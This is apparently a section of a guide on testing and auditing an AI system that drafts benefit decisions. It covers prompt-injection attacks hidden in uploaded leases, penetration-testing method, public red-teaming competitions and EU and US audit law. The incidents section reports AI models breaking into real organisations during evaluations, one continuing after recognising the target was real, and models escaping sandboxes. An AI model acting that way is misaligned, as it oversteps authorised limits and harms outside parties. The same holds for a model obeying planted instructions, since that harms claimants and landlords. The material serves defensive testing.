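Suppose the supplier plans to withdraw the agency's current model in three months and offers a replacement. The agency's fixed test set contains 400 attacks that the current version blocked when they were last run. Testers run each one on the new version, changing nothing else, and 3 succeed. That is 0.75%, but with only 400 attacks, the true rate for similar attacks could be from about 0.15% to 2.2%. The new version writes better drafts and holds fewer legitimate documents, so the project manager wants to release it.

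The testers first check whether these failures are new. Some of the 400 attacks may occasionally succeed against the current version too, and one earlier run could have missed this. They run the three attacks 20 times on each version:

| Attack hidden in a lease | Successes, current version | Successes, new version | Result of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to approve the claim | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | The program refuses the database entry, but the system doesn't hold the draft |
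| A false, higher rent | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | The draft contains the wrong rent, and the system doesn't hold it |
| The same false rent in Polish | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 | As above |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The false rent is a real regression, and it could lead to an overpayment if a caseworker signs the draft without checking the lease. The testers then write 50 variations of that attack, of which one succeeds on the current version and 22 succeed on the new one. A letting agent who found this weakness would succeed about 44% of the time, so the overall rate of 0.75% greatly understates the risk.

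The new version also blocks nine attacks that the current one lets through, so the manager might argue that it is safer overall. That argument is weak because attackers tend to repeat whatever works rather than choose their methods at random. It would be stronger if the nine attacks could cause as much harm as the false rent, but then neither version would be safe enough, and caseworkers should process housing claims by hand until one was.

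The agency should keep the current version for now and use the three months to fix the new one. Ordinary code could compare the rent the model extracts with the text visible on the page and hold the draft if they differ. Adding the two known phrases to a filter would make the failed tests pass, but most variations of the attack would still work. After the fix, testers should rerun all 400 attacks, the 50 variations and the honest documents, because the fix may cause new failures.

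If the fix isn't ready when the supplier withdraws the old model, the agency can release the new version but require a caseworker to enter the rent from the original lease before the system drafts a decision on any housing claim. This would take longer, but the false rent could no longer affect the award.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose.

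A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43, even if the same agency continues to use the system. For benefits systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It must recheck its quality management and technical documentation and update its declaration of compliance. A deployer that substantially modifies another organisation's high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25 and takes on all of a provider's duties. Under ETSI's definitions, operators can also become providers by changing a system. The benefits agency is already the provider, but a neighbouring agency that borrowed the system and replaced its model could become one too.

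Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt would not be a substantial modification. Using the system to select claimants for fraud investigations would almost certainly be one, because it changes the system's purpose. Whether replacing the model counts is less clear. If the original assessment described how the agency would replace the model and which thresholds the replacement had to meet, a replacement that meets them is a planned change. Releasing the new version with the false-rent weakness would fall outside such a plan and would also affect compliance with Article 15, so it would probably be a substantial modification.

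The Act leaves some doubt about which changes count as substantial. The definition covers changes that affect compliance, while the preamble refers to changes that "may affect" it and gives a new software architecture as an example. Under the preamble's broader wording, an unplanned change of model could count even if every test went well. Article 96 requires the Commission to publish guidelines on this. An agency can avoid most of the problem by planning its model changes in the first assessment, and it should record its reasons each time it decides that a change is not substantial.

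The Act also makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This exception wouldn't cover a change caused by poisoned data, because the provider wouldn't have planned it.

### Retiring the system

When the agency retires the system, applicants may keep sending documents to its old address. The agency should redirect these documents to caseworkers, and the old connection should refuse everything else. Developers also have to find and shut down forgotten test copies of the system. An old copy no longer receives fixes, and if it still has a working database password, an attacker could use it to change live claims.

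The agency should therefore start by revoking the system's database password, its key for the supplier's model, its credentials for the employment service and any staff accounts that existed only for this system. It has to make the database reject the old password, not just delete the password from a settings file, because someone may have copied it.

Next, the agency separates the records it has to keep from those it can delete. Flagged documents and their logs may still matter to an appeal. Article 18 of the AI Act requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes into service. ETSI requires the organisation to involve its data custodians, who control how it uses its data. ETSI's guide recommends that these custodians confirm each deletion.

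A model fine-tuned on case files may be able to reproduce parts of them even after the agency deletes the files, so the agency should delete the model too, along with the search index, the stored prompts and the backups it kept for rollback. It should also ask the supplier to delete its copies and confirm this in writing. Another agency that takes over the model could inherit a hidden backdoor as well as personal data, so it is safer to give that agency the documentation and let it train its own model.

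For encrypted storage, the agency can make the data unreadable by destroying every copy of the encryption key. It must first move any records it has to keep to storage with a different key.

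## How penetration testing of an AI system works

In a penetration test, testers try to cause a specific harm in a specific system, such as a payment into an account that no caseworker chose, and they may combine any weaknesses they find. Release tests, by contrast, mostly measure how often known attacks succeed.

Developers use benchmarks to compare how different systems perform on the same tasks. AgentDojo, for example, measures how well a model resists attacks in a simulated bank, but it doesn't test whether the agency's email gateway removes hidden text. Red teaming is broader than penetration testing. A red team may look for biased or offensive answers as well as security flaws, and it often works without a fixed list of targets.

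Definitions of penetration testing vary. OWASP's *AI security testing* uses "pentesting" for tests of conventional software and treats attacks on the model as part of red teaming, yet its penetration-testing scheme for AI agents covers both. The benefits agency needs both kinds of test because an attacker can use a flaw in either the software or the model. Suppose it hires two testers for three weeks.

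### Permission and scope

Breaking into a computer system without permission is generally a crime, so the testers need written authorisation from someone entitled to give it. The agency can authorise attacks on its own software but not on its supplier's servers or the employment service. It should get consent from both organisations or replace their services with stand-ins. Even if the testers attack only the agency's software, the agency needs to warn the supplier in advance, since the supplier may suspend a customer whose requests look like hacking.

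The authorisation should cover:

- the systems, accounts and document routes that the testers may attack, and those they must leave alone
- the testers' names and the dates of the test
- the point at which they must stop, for example before opening a real applicant's medical file
- whom to call, at any hour, if they reach something outside the scope
- how they will store and later delete what they find

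The testers work on a copy of the system that contains records of invented applicants. OWASP advises using the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as the live system. If the copy has a newer filter, the results are for a different system from the one real applicants use.

### Likely attackers and what they know

A threat model sets out who might attack, what they want and what they can reach. The letting agent wants money and controls the wording of his leases, but can't log in to the system. The caseworker with a cousin on benefits can log in but can't change the software. A contractor who edits the guidance library could alter the rules for every claim. For each attacker, the testers set a goal they can check, such as changing the payee on a test claim without a caseworker entering the new bank account number.

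They also have to agree how much the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues describe three levels of access to a model. An attacker with the most access can inspect the model's parameters and internal activity. One with less access sees its outputs with their scores, and one with the least sees only the final output. The letting agent has even less access, because he never sees the draft decision and learns only whether the money arrives.

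The agency should still give its testers the system prompt, the list of tools and the design of the filters, because they have only three weeks, while a real attacker may have years or a contact on the staff who reveals these details. Nasr and colleagues also recommend giving human testers the details of every defence. The test report should state what knowledge each successful attack required, so that the agency can judge who could carry it out.

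### Mapping the routes into the system

Before attacking, the testers list every place where outside text or data can enter. For the benefits system, the list might begin like this:

| Route | Who can put something there | What the testers send |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker's text box | Staff, or someone with a stolen password | Requests to override a rule or open a closed case |
| Web upload and email gateway | Applicants and anyone who writes their documents | The same test lease by both routes |
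| Photographs and scans | The same people | Instructions in small print, and altered figures |
| Employment service's replies | Employers, and anyone who breaks into the service | A reply with an instruction in the job title |
| Guidance library | Editors, and anyone with their access | A page with a false rule |
| Notes from earlier claims | Caseworkers and the system itself | A note that quotes a planted instruction |

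People tend to forget the last route. If the system summarises a lease and stores the summary, a line planted in the lease may reappear months later as part of the agency's own records. OWASP treats an untested route as a finding in itself, so the testers' report should list any routes they had no time to test.

### Testing the surrounding software

Testers first check that each control works when nobody is attacking it. Otherwise, when an attack succeeds, they can't tell whether it defeated the control or the control never worked.

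The testers then bypass the model and send requests directly to the program that carries out its actions. If they use the system's own credentials to request approval of claim 4471, the program should refuse. OWASP recommends this test because a rule that exists only in the system prompt won't stop such a request. The testers also look for other functions that change the same records, switch off the document filter to see whether the program refuses to act without it, and check whether the system can alter its own logs.

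The search index needs separate tests. The testers use one caseworker's credentials to search it for cases she isn't allowed to see. If the index returns a passage from one of them, it has failed, even if the model doesn't quote the passage, because the data has already left the part of the system that was allowed to hold it. The testers also delete a guidance page and check that it disappears from the index and from any temporary copies. Finally, they try ordinary attacks on web forms and file converters, which don't depend on the AI.

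Most of these tests give the same result each time, so one success is enough to prove a flaw.

### Testing the model

The testers start with a collection of known attacks and adapt them to the agency's work, since an instruction to reveal a credit-card number is a poor test of a system that holds none. They vary the wording, language, encoding and layout, then run each version several times. They submit test leases through the real upload page instead of pasting the text into a prompt, so that the attacks go through the same filters as a real lease.

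OWASP suggests checking that a search of the guidance library returns the planted page before checking whether the model follows the planted instructions. If the search never returns the page, the test doesn't show whether the model would resist them. The testers should also plant text in pages that match a query poorly, because search software sometimes returns them.

Some attacks need more than one message. A caseworker might begin with a reasonable question about exceptions to the savings limit and move towards her cousin's claim over ten messages. A model that refuses a direct request may agree when the user builds up to it gradually, so the testers measure the two kinds of attack separately.

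They can also test the people who approve actions. With the agency's agreement, they could mark test requests as urgent, or hide a harmful change of payee among 60 harmless requests. The purpose is to find out whether the approval screen works under pressure, so their report shouldn't name the caseworkers who clicked "yes".

### Joining weaknesses into an attack

Suppose the testers find three faults. The document filter misses a hidden line in one style of lease. The model sometimes follows the instruction in that line and tries to change the landlord's bank account. The main function for changing accounts correctly blocks the change, but an older function for correcting contact details can also write to the account field and has no check.

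Each fault might get a low rating on its own, because the filter only has to catch most attacks, the model usually ignores the line, and no caseworker has used the old function for years. Together they allow a letting agent to redirect rent without an account on the system. The testers show this by carrying out the whole attack on an invented claim, until the database holds the wrong account number. That persuades a manager more easily than three separate warnings, and it shows the developers which repair would stop the attack.

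### Reporting an attack that works 4 times in 50

The attack succeeds once while the testers are developing it. They then run it 50 more times, each in a fresh session, and the account changes in 4 of those runs. The first success doesn't count towards the success rate, because it was the reason they chose to repeat this attack.

A plain "vulnerable" or "not reproducible" would mislead the agency, depending on which run the reader happened to see. A developer who tried the attack ten times would have about a 43% chance of seeing no success at all. OWASP therefore asks testers to report how to reproduce each finding and how often it succeeded. The entry might read:

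| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | A hidden line in an uploaded lease changes the account that receives the rent |
| Rate | 4 of 50 runs, or 8% (95% confidence interval: 2.2% to 19.2%) |
| Rate at each stage | The filter missed the line in 50 of 50 runs, the model requested the change in 4 of 50, and the old function carried it out in 4 of 4 |
| Conditions | Release number, settings, upload route and dates |
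| Knowledge needed | The name of the old function |
| What the caseworker saw | A normal draft with no warning |
| Evidence | The lease, the tool requests and the database log for all 50 runs |

The rates at each stage show where the defence failed. Here the model gave a good deal of protection, but the filter and the old function gave none. If the report listed only the overall 8%, the developers might spend a month retraining the model and leave the function unchanged.

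### Severity, repair and retest

Severity depends on how much harm an attack does as well as how often it succeeds. An attack that makes the system recite part of its prompt in 50 runs out of 50 may do little harm, whereas the bank-account attack moves money. For agents, OWASP lists four factors: how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect lasts beyond the session, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. A changed account number lasts until somebody notices, and the agency may never recover the rent.

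OWASP also advises assuming that attackers already know the attack. With an 8% chance of success per lease, a letting agent who put the line in 30 leases would have about a 92% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. An alert that reached staff before the next payment would lower the severity, but this attack triggers none. The testers should rate its severity as high.

The developers remove the old function's access to the account field. The testers confirm this by sending the request directly, then look for any other function that can write to the field. If they find none, they can close the finding about redirected rent, since the model's mistakes can no longer change an account.

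The model's behaviour needs its own entry, because the same planted line might do harm in a new way through the next tool. Suppose an attack succeeds 4 times in 50, then fails 50 times in a row after the developers change the system prompt. If the true success rate was originally 8%, an unrepaired model would produce those 50 failures only about 1.5% of the time. But 4 successes in 50 are also consistent with a true rate of 2.2%, and at that rate an unrepaired model would pass about one 50-attempt retest in three. It would take about 135 failures in a row to bring that chance down to 5%.

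Even then, the testers have shown only that one attack became rarer. They also need to try new variations and leases that contain no attack, as after any other change. They should record the model's weakness as "reduced", with the new figures beside it, and the function's as "fixed", since the developers can point to the code that makes the change impossible.

### Three guides to testing

OWASP's general procedure has eight steps, from agreeing the objectives to retesting after repairs, with more detailed advice for agents and for systems that search documents. ETSI's 2024 report on security testing catalogues techniques, including metamorphic testing. The third guide is prEN 18282, the draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC.

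| | OWASP | ETSI's testing report | Draft prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The whole system, including tools, searches and human approval | A single machine-learning component | Weaknesses specific to AI |
| Prompt injection | A nine-step procedure | No section on it | No test type of its own |
| Altered images | Named as a threat to test for | 19 attack techniques | Adversarial testing |
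| Poisoned data | False documents planted by routes a real attacker could use | No section on it | Poisoning resistance testing |
| How much testing is enough | A minimum that the testers set beforehand | Coverage measures and stop criteria | Acceptance criteria |

ETSI's report is most useful for testing the software that reads payslips. It lists 19 techniques for creating adversarial examples, of which 12 require full knowledge of the model and 7 require none, so the testers can choose techniques that match the attackers in their threat model. The report's coverage measures deserve more caution. One of these, neuron coverage, counts how many of a network's units the tests activate, much as programmers count the lines of code their tests run. A paper by Dong and colleagues, which the report cites, found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness.

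Tests based on the two European documents would miss half of the bank-account attack. ETSI's report leaves out tests of how components work together. The draft standard includes "composite and red-team testing", which is the most similar to the three-week test, but it doesn't cover conventional software, such as the unprotected function. OWASP recommends testing AI and conventional software together. The agency could plan the work with OWASP's procedure, apply ETSI's techniques for scanned documents and use the draft's test types as a checklist for its legal file.

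### What two public competitions found

Large competitions give some idea of how often skilled attackers succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, with sponsors that included the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people competed for prizes totalling $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 got an agent to break one of its rules. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour.

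That is about 3.4% of attempts. The paper's success rates are higher because they count user sessions, which can contain several attempts. By that measure, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. The higher rate for indirect attacks is a concern for an agency that worries mainly about uploaded leases.

Larger or more capable models were not consistently safer. The organisers then chose 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. Most models failed on nearly all behaviours within ten tries per behaviour, though each attack had already worked on at least one model.

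*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition on the same platform, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 newer models, using only indirect attacks. An attack normally had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, an assistant marks an urgent email as read and gives its user an ordinary summary of the inbox. Concealment matters to the benefits agency too, because a caseworker who sees a normal draft has no reason to open the logs.

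Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios. The tasks, models and definition of success differed from those in the first competition, so the similar overall rate of 3.2% doesn't show that nothing had improved. The rate also overstates the danger from a letting agent, because participants could read the whole conversation that preceded their planted text and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

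Attacks on each model kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate, so a week without a success doesn't mean that no working attacks remain. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, a team that makes 200 independent attempts has about a 37% chance of finding nothing. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, which is another reason to report success rates.

The results also depend on which attacks the testers start with. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those taken from successful attempts on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. But Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, all of which had beaten Qwen and failed on every closed model in the study. They keep the stronger ones private to prevent misuse and offer tests with the full set on request. If the agency's supplier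 provides a closed model, a perfect score on the public set alone will be almost no evidence that the system can resist stronger attacks.

### Human and automated testers

Software can send thousands of leases overnight and keep changing the wording. People are better at noticing that an old function still works. In a comparison on selected scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues found that automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time. The two people the agency is hiring may not match that result, because the competition drew more than 500 participants.

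AI agents may do better on ordinary networks. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared how well ten professionals and seven AI agents found weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall. It found nine real vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, against $60 for a professional. Most of the existing agents did worse than most of the professionals. The agents also raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with software that needs a mouse and screen.

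The network wasn't an AI system, so the study provides little evidence about planted instructions. Both comparisons used models from 2025, and newer ones have probably narrowed the gap. For now, the agency could use automated tools to run the many variations and repeats, and have people choose the goals, combine the weaknesses and check every finding. An automated tester that can break into computers needs tighter limits than a person does, as several companies discovered in 2026.

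### When tests reach real organisations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which AI models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six with such break-ins, affecting three organisations.

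In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's passwords to gain further access. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

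None of this took advanced hacking. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and raised the number of incidents to four, all in tests built by the same partner.

OpenAI confirmed that a misconfigured Irregular environment had let its models reach the public internet too. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all broke into outside organisations during Irregular's tests. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta has confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness at a company Meta didn't name.

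Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the tester's account. Its engineers had checked the fictional company's name but missed a little-known real domain. The models' instructions gave the target's internal addresses, and most runs stayed there. Anthropic says the prompt didn't limit where else a model could look. The incidents happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, and the logs were hard to search because everyone expected to see attacks in them. Irregular also says it usually had two or three days to complete a round of tests, which probably made the problem worse.

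Correct settings would have prevented these incidents, but they aren't always enough. In the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. In another case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

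The agency's test is far less dangerous, but a successful test attack could still send out personal data or move real money if the copy of the benefits system keeps a working connection to the employment service or the bank. Before the first run, the testers should block outside connections at the network and test the block by trying to get past it themselves, since telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't remove that access. Invented employers and landlords need web domains that nobody can register, such as those ending in ".test". Someone should watch the run as it happens and be able to cut the power. Afterwards, the testers must delete every planted page and document, or the next backup could carry them into the live system.

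### What a clean result leaves open

If the testers find nothing, the agency knows only that two people with a certain amount of time and knowledge failed to break one version of the system. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence doesn't prove it is robust. The testers should therefore report what they tested and found without claiming that the system is secure. They would state that they knew the system prompt, sent 2,400 documents based on 80 distinct attacks through four routes, caused no forbidden database entry, and did not test replies from the employment service.

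Critics call much red teaming "security theatre", meaning it reassures people without protecting them much. The organisation under test often picks the testers, sets the scope and decides what to publish. It can then announce that experts have attacked its product, and outsiders can't tell whether the system was strong or the test was weak. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues lend this view some support, since they broke defences that had looked nearly perfect in fixed tests.

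Defenders of red teaming reply that these are faults in how organisations run and report their tests. The two competitions produced more than 70,000 successful attacks, and the organisers of the second gave each developer the attacks on its own models to help it work on the weaknesses. Finding the old function in the benefits system would protect tenants' rent even if the agency had ordered the test only to impress a minister. The criticism is persuasive against a press release that says a product "passed red teaming", but much less so against a report that lists the test's scope, failed attempts and gaps.

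The agency can also check how well its testers find weaknesses. Before they start, a developer hides a few known weaknesses in the copy of the system, such as a second function that can change a bank account. If the testers miss most of these, their failure to find other weaknesses is only weak evidence that the system has no others.

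## What security audits examine and what they can establish

A security auditor starts with a written requirement, such as a rule that only a caseworker can change who receives a tenant's rent, and looks for evidence that the agency meets it. That evidence includes design documents, settings, logs, records of repairs, and a penetration tester's report on whether an attempt to redirect the rent worked. An audit can therefore cover every release in a year, whereas a three-week penetration test covers one release. But auditors depend mostly on records that other people made, which may be incomplete or wrong.

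ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) describes how a conventional audit works under the international guidelines in ISO 19011. Auditors identify the requirements, plan the work, and gather evidence through interviews, observation and documents. They compare the evidence with the requirements, report their findings and later check the fixes.

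### Following one requirement through the records

Suppose the agency's specification contains the rule that no uploaded document may cause a database write. An auditor would object to the wording before looking at any software. Saving a draft decision is a database write, and nearly every draft depends on uploaded documents, so the system breaks the rule on almost every claim. The word "cause" is a problem too, because no log reliably shows why a model requested an action. The agency could rewrite the rule like this:

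> The system must not change a claim's status, its payee or any other field that affects a payment unless a caseworker has approved that change.

An auditor can check this version because the database records each change and the approval screen records each approval. She then follows the rule through the agency's records. In this example, an older, unprotected function can change bank accounts, and nobody has found it yet.

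| Record | What the auditor expects | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Response specification | The rule, its owner and the date of approval | All present |
| Design record | Every function that can write to a payment field, with the check on each | The older function is missing |
| Permission settings | Only the database rights that the design allows | The system can write to every field of a claim, a right left over from a data transfer |
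| Test report | Attempts to break the rule through every function, on the release in use | Testers used release 14, but release 16 is live |
| Logs | An approval for every change to a payment field | Three changes of payee have no approval |
| Corrective action | The cause, the repair, a retest and a review of affected claims | A developer changed the system prompt and closed the case without a retest |

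She reads the permissions from the live database because a screenshot shows only what someone chose to capture. The approval log alone would show no problem, because it lists the approvals that the program requested and the older function never requests one. She finds the three changes by comparing that log with the database's record.

Auditors often check only a sample, which would probably have missed this fault. If the agency made 5,000 changes of payee in the year and the auditor picked 60 at random, the chance of picking any of the three unapproved changes would be about 4%. A clean sample of 60 would be consistent with up to about 5% of all the changes, or 250, lacking approval. Software can check all 5,000 for approval in minutes.

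The last row is the most worrying because the agency already had a warning. A tenant had complained that her rent went astray, and the developer responded by telling the model not to use the older function. The model may ignore that instruction. The auditor would ask the agency to remove the function's access to the account field, repeat the test and trace the three payments.

Other requirements are much harder to check from the logs. For example, the specification also requires the system to hold a draft when a lease contains a planted instruction. The logs record the planted instructions that the system noticed, but if it missed one, the claim looks like any other. The auditor therefore has to rely on test results for this requirement, despite their limits.

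### Who carries out the assessment under the AI Act

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, some providers can carry out the conformity assessment themselves and others need an outside body, depending on the type of system:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, including public benefits and recruitment | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
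| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | Whoever that product's law requires, often a notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has approved to do such assessments. In some cases, such as biometric systems for the police, a public supervisor does them instead. If prEN 18282 is delayed, no harmonised standard would cover cybersecurity, which could lead a maker of face-recognition software to use a notified body. The benefits agency would do its own assessment with or without the delay.

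In a self-assessment, the agency checks its quality management system and technical documentation, then confirms that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. No outsider has to examine the system first, though a supervisor may investigate later. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited outside assessment, at least initially, partly because professional certifiers' experience was in product safety. That concern is reasonable, but the limit lets the people who built the payment controls approve them. The agency could still hire an outside auditor for those controls.

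An agency that wants to show conformity with EN 304 223, ETSI's security standard, also needs an agreed way to check it, which TS 104 216 is meant to provide. Wired-Gov described TS 104 216 as still in development in January 2026, so the agency should check that a final edition exists before writing it into a contract. Without a final edition, assessors have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. As evidence that a recovery plan has been tested, one assessor might accept meeting minutes, while another might want to see staff restore the database.

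### From single audits to continuous checks

A yearly audit can be out of date within a week if the supplier replaces the model. ETSI (2026) argued in its January announcement of TS 104 008 that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining. The specification describes how to automate much of the auditing. The AI Act does not require this method, but ETSI expects future harmonised standards to require something like it.

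The provider first collects the requirements that apply to its system and identifies the risks behind each one. It then turns each requirement into a metric with a unit, a threshold and a schedule. For the payment rule, the metric could be the number of changes to payment fields without a matching approval. The threshold would be zero, and software would check the number every night. Evidence can come from logs, settings, model parameters, samples of data, test results and incident reports.

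A planned event, such as a scheduled review or an update, or a warning sign, such as a security anomaly or a drop in performance, can trigger a new assessment. The software also runs an assessment whenever the provider deploys a new model. But if the supplier changes a hosted model without telling anyone, only a scheduled check or a visible symptom will trigger one.

Software compares the measurements with the thresholds and writes a report. Who reviews it depends on the route:

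- In a self-assessment, the provider reviews the report and records whether the system conforms.
- In an outside assessment, an independent body examines the report and its evidence and reaches its own conclusion.
- For certification, an accredited body audits the results and decides whether to issue or withdraw a certificate. It can also connect its software to the provider's evidence, so that a bad result automatically triggers a withdrawal.

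If results miss the threshold, the system's conformity status has to change. In one of ETSI's examples, a sales-forecasting model is rated "non-conformant (temporary)" because its incoming data no longer resembles its training data. The report gives the provider eight days to retrain the model, and the plan does not include taking it out of use. That may be acceptable for sales forecasts, but the benefits system should lose its write access as soon as an unapproved change of payee appears.

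An audit's result depends heavily on the thresholds, which the provider sets. ETSI's other example is an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and must not reveal personal data. The requirement is that no answers or logs contain readable personal data, but the metric allows it in up to 0.5% of them. The company chose that limit because detection tools raise false alarms. The system passes with a measured rate of 0.3%, which would mean 600 apparent leaks among 200,000 answers and log entries.

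The true leak rate could be higher than the reported 0.3%. If the scanner misses half of the leaks and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.6%, which is over the limit. ETSI requires providers to identify known sources of measurement uncertainty, including any AI inside the testing tool, but the example report gives the 0.3% without a margin of error. An outside auditor should therefore examine the threshold and the scanner before accepting the result. Under the specification, outside auditors verify or formally accept the provider's scope and metrics only "where applicable", which could allow them to do very little.

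Continuous checks suit the payment rule because every change leaves a record. Planted instructions are rare in live documents, so these checks provide little evidence of resistance to them unless the agency adds test attacks.

### Illinois and California

Two American states passed laws on AI audits in 2026. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's main section, which requires it to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are the risks of a model contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological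 weapon.

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Act does not define internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state authorities also receive the redacted copy.

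If the agency's supplier falls under the Act, its audit could reveal poor protection against tampering with unreleased models, because the framework has to cover that. It probably won't reveal how often a model obeys a hidden line in a lease, since a few stolen rent payments are far below the catastrophic threshold. The audit might cover prompt injection if the developer's framework treats hijacked agents as a route to a major cyberattack. The Act lists the subjects a framework must address but doesn't set a required level of protection, so a developer could pass the audit by faithfully following a weak framework.

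California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, but any requirement to have an audit comes from other laws. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without joining a state register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit examines controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, so an audit of defences against planted instructions would count only if complying with some state law required those defences.

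According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an executive order has since brought the register's opening forward to 2027. A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier for auditors who can demonstrate expertise in AI risks. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under that law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives companies a reason to buy an audit, though how much it would help in court is unclear.

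The most useful provision of AB 1405 for questions about unauthorised inputs requires auditors to report anything within the scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in their evidence or access. An auditor of a Californian benefits system would have to disclose, for example, that they were supposed to examine replies from the employment service but never received them. However, the report goes to the organisation that ordered it, and the law does not require publication.

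There is no equivalent federal law. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that the White House accord six technology companies signed in September 2026 calls for outside audits but is voluntary. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes that several bills in Congress would make independent audits mandatory, but none had become law by late November.

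### Paying the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting that client. Illinois and California address this only in part. Illinois bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bans any payment that depends on the audit's result. California bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from negotiating for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the California bill would have barred them from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit.

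Neither law stops a developer from choosing its auditor and replacing a strict one the next year. The risk of lenient audits may be greater in Illinois, because so few companies meet the Act's threshold that losing one client could cost an auditor much of its business.

Little direct evidence exists on the quality of AI security audits, but an experiment on pollution audits suggests that how auditors are paid matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran it for two years in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Some industrial plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Other plants had randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited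 then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Still, a public agency could easily copy the arrangement. A ministry or national audit office could choose and pay the auditor, then have a second team recheck part of the work.

### Access and expertise

An audit's findings are limited by what the auditor can see. Illinois gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but lets developers forbid copying and restrict note-taking. Developers have good reason to protect model weights and descriptions of working attacks, but an auditor who can't take test logs away will struggle to count the successful attacks again or ask a colleague to check her figures. Under the AI Act, a notified body can demand access to the model itself only when other ways of checking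 have proved insufficient.

The agency's auditor will probably have no access to the supplier's model. This matters more for hidden backdoors or changes to the supplier's servers than for the payment rule, which the agency enforces with ordinary code it controls. ETSI's specification allows a company's automated assessment to draw on a supplier's results, so the agency could include the supplier's current status in its own report. That helps only if the supplier offers such a connection and someone independent has checked the supplier's results.

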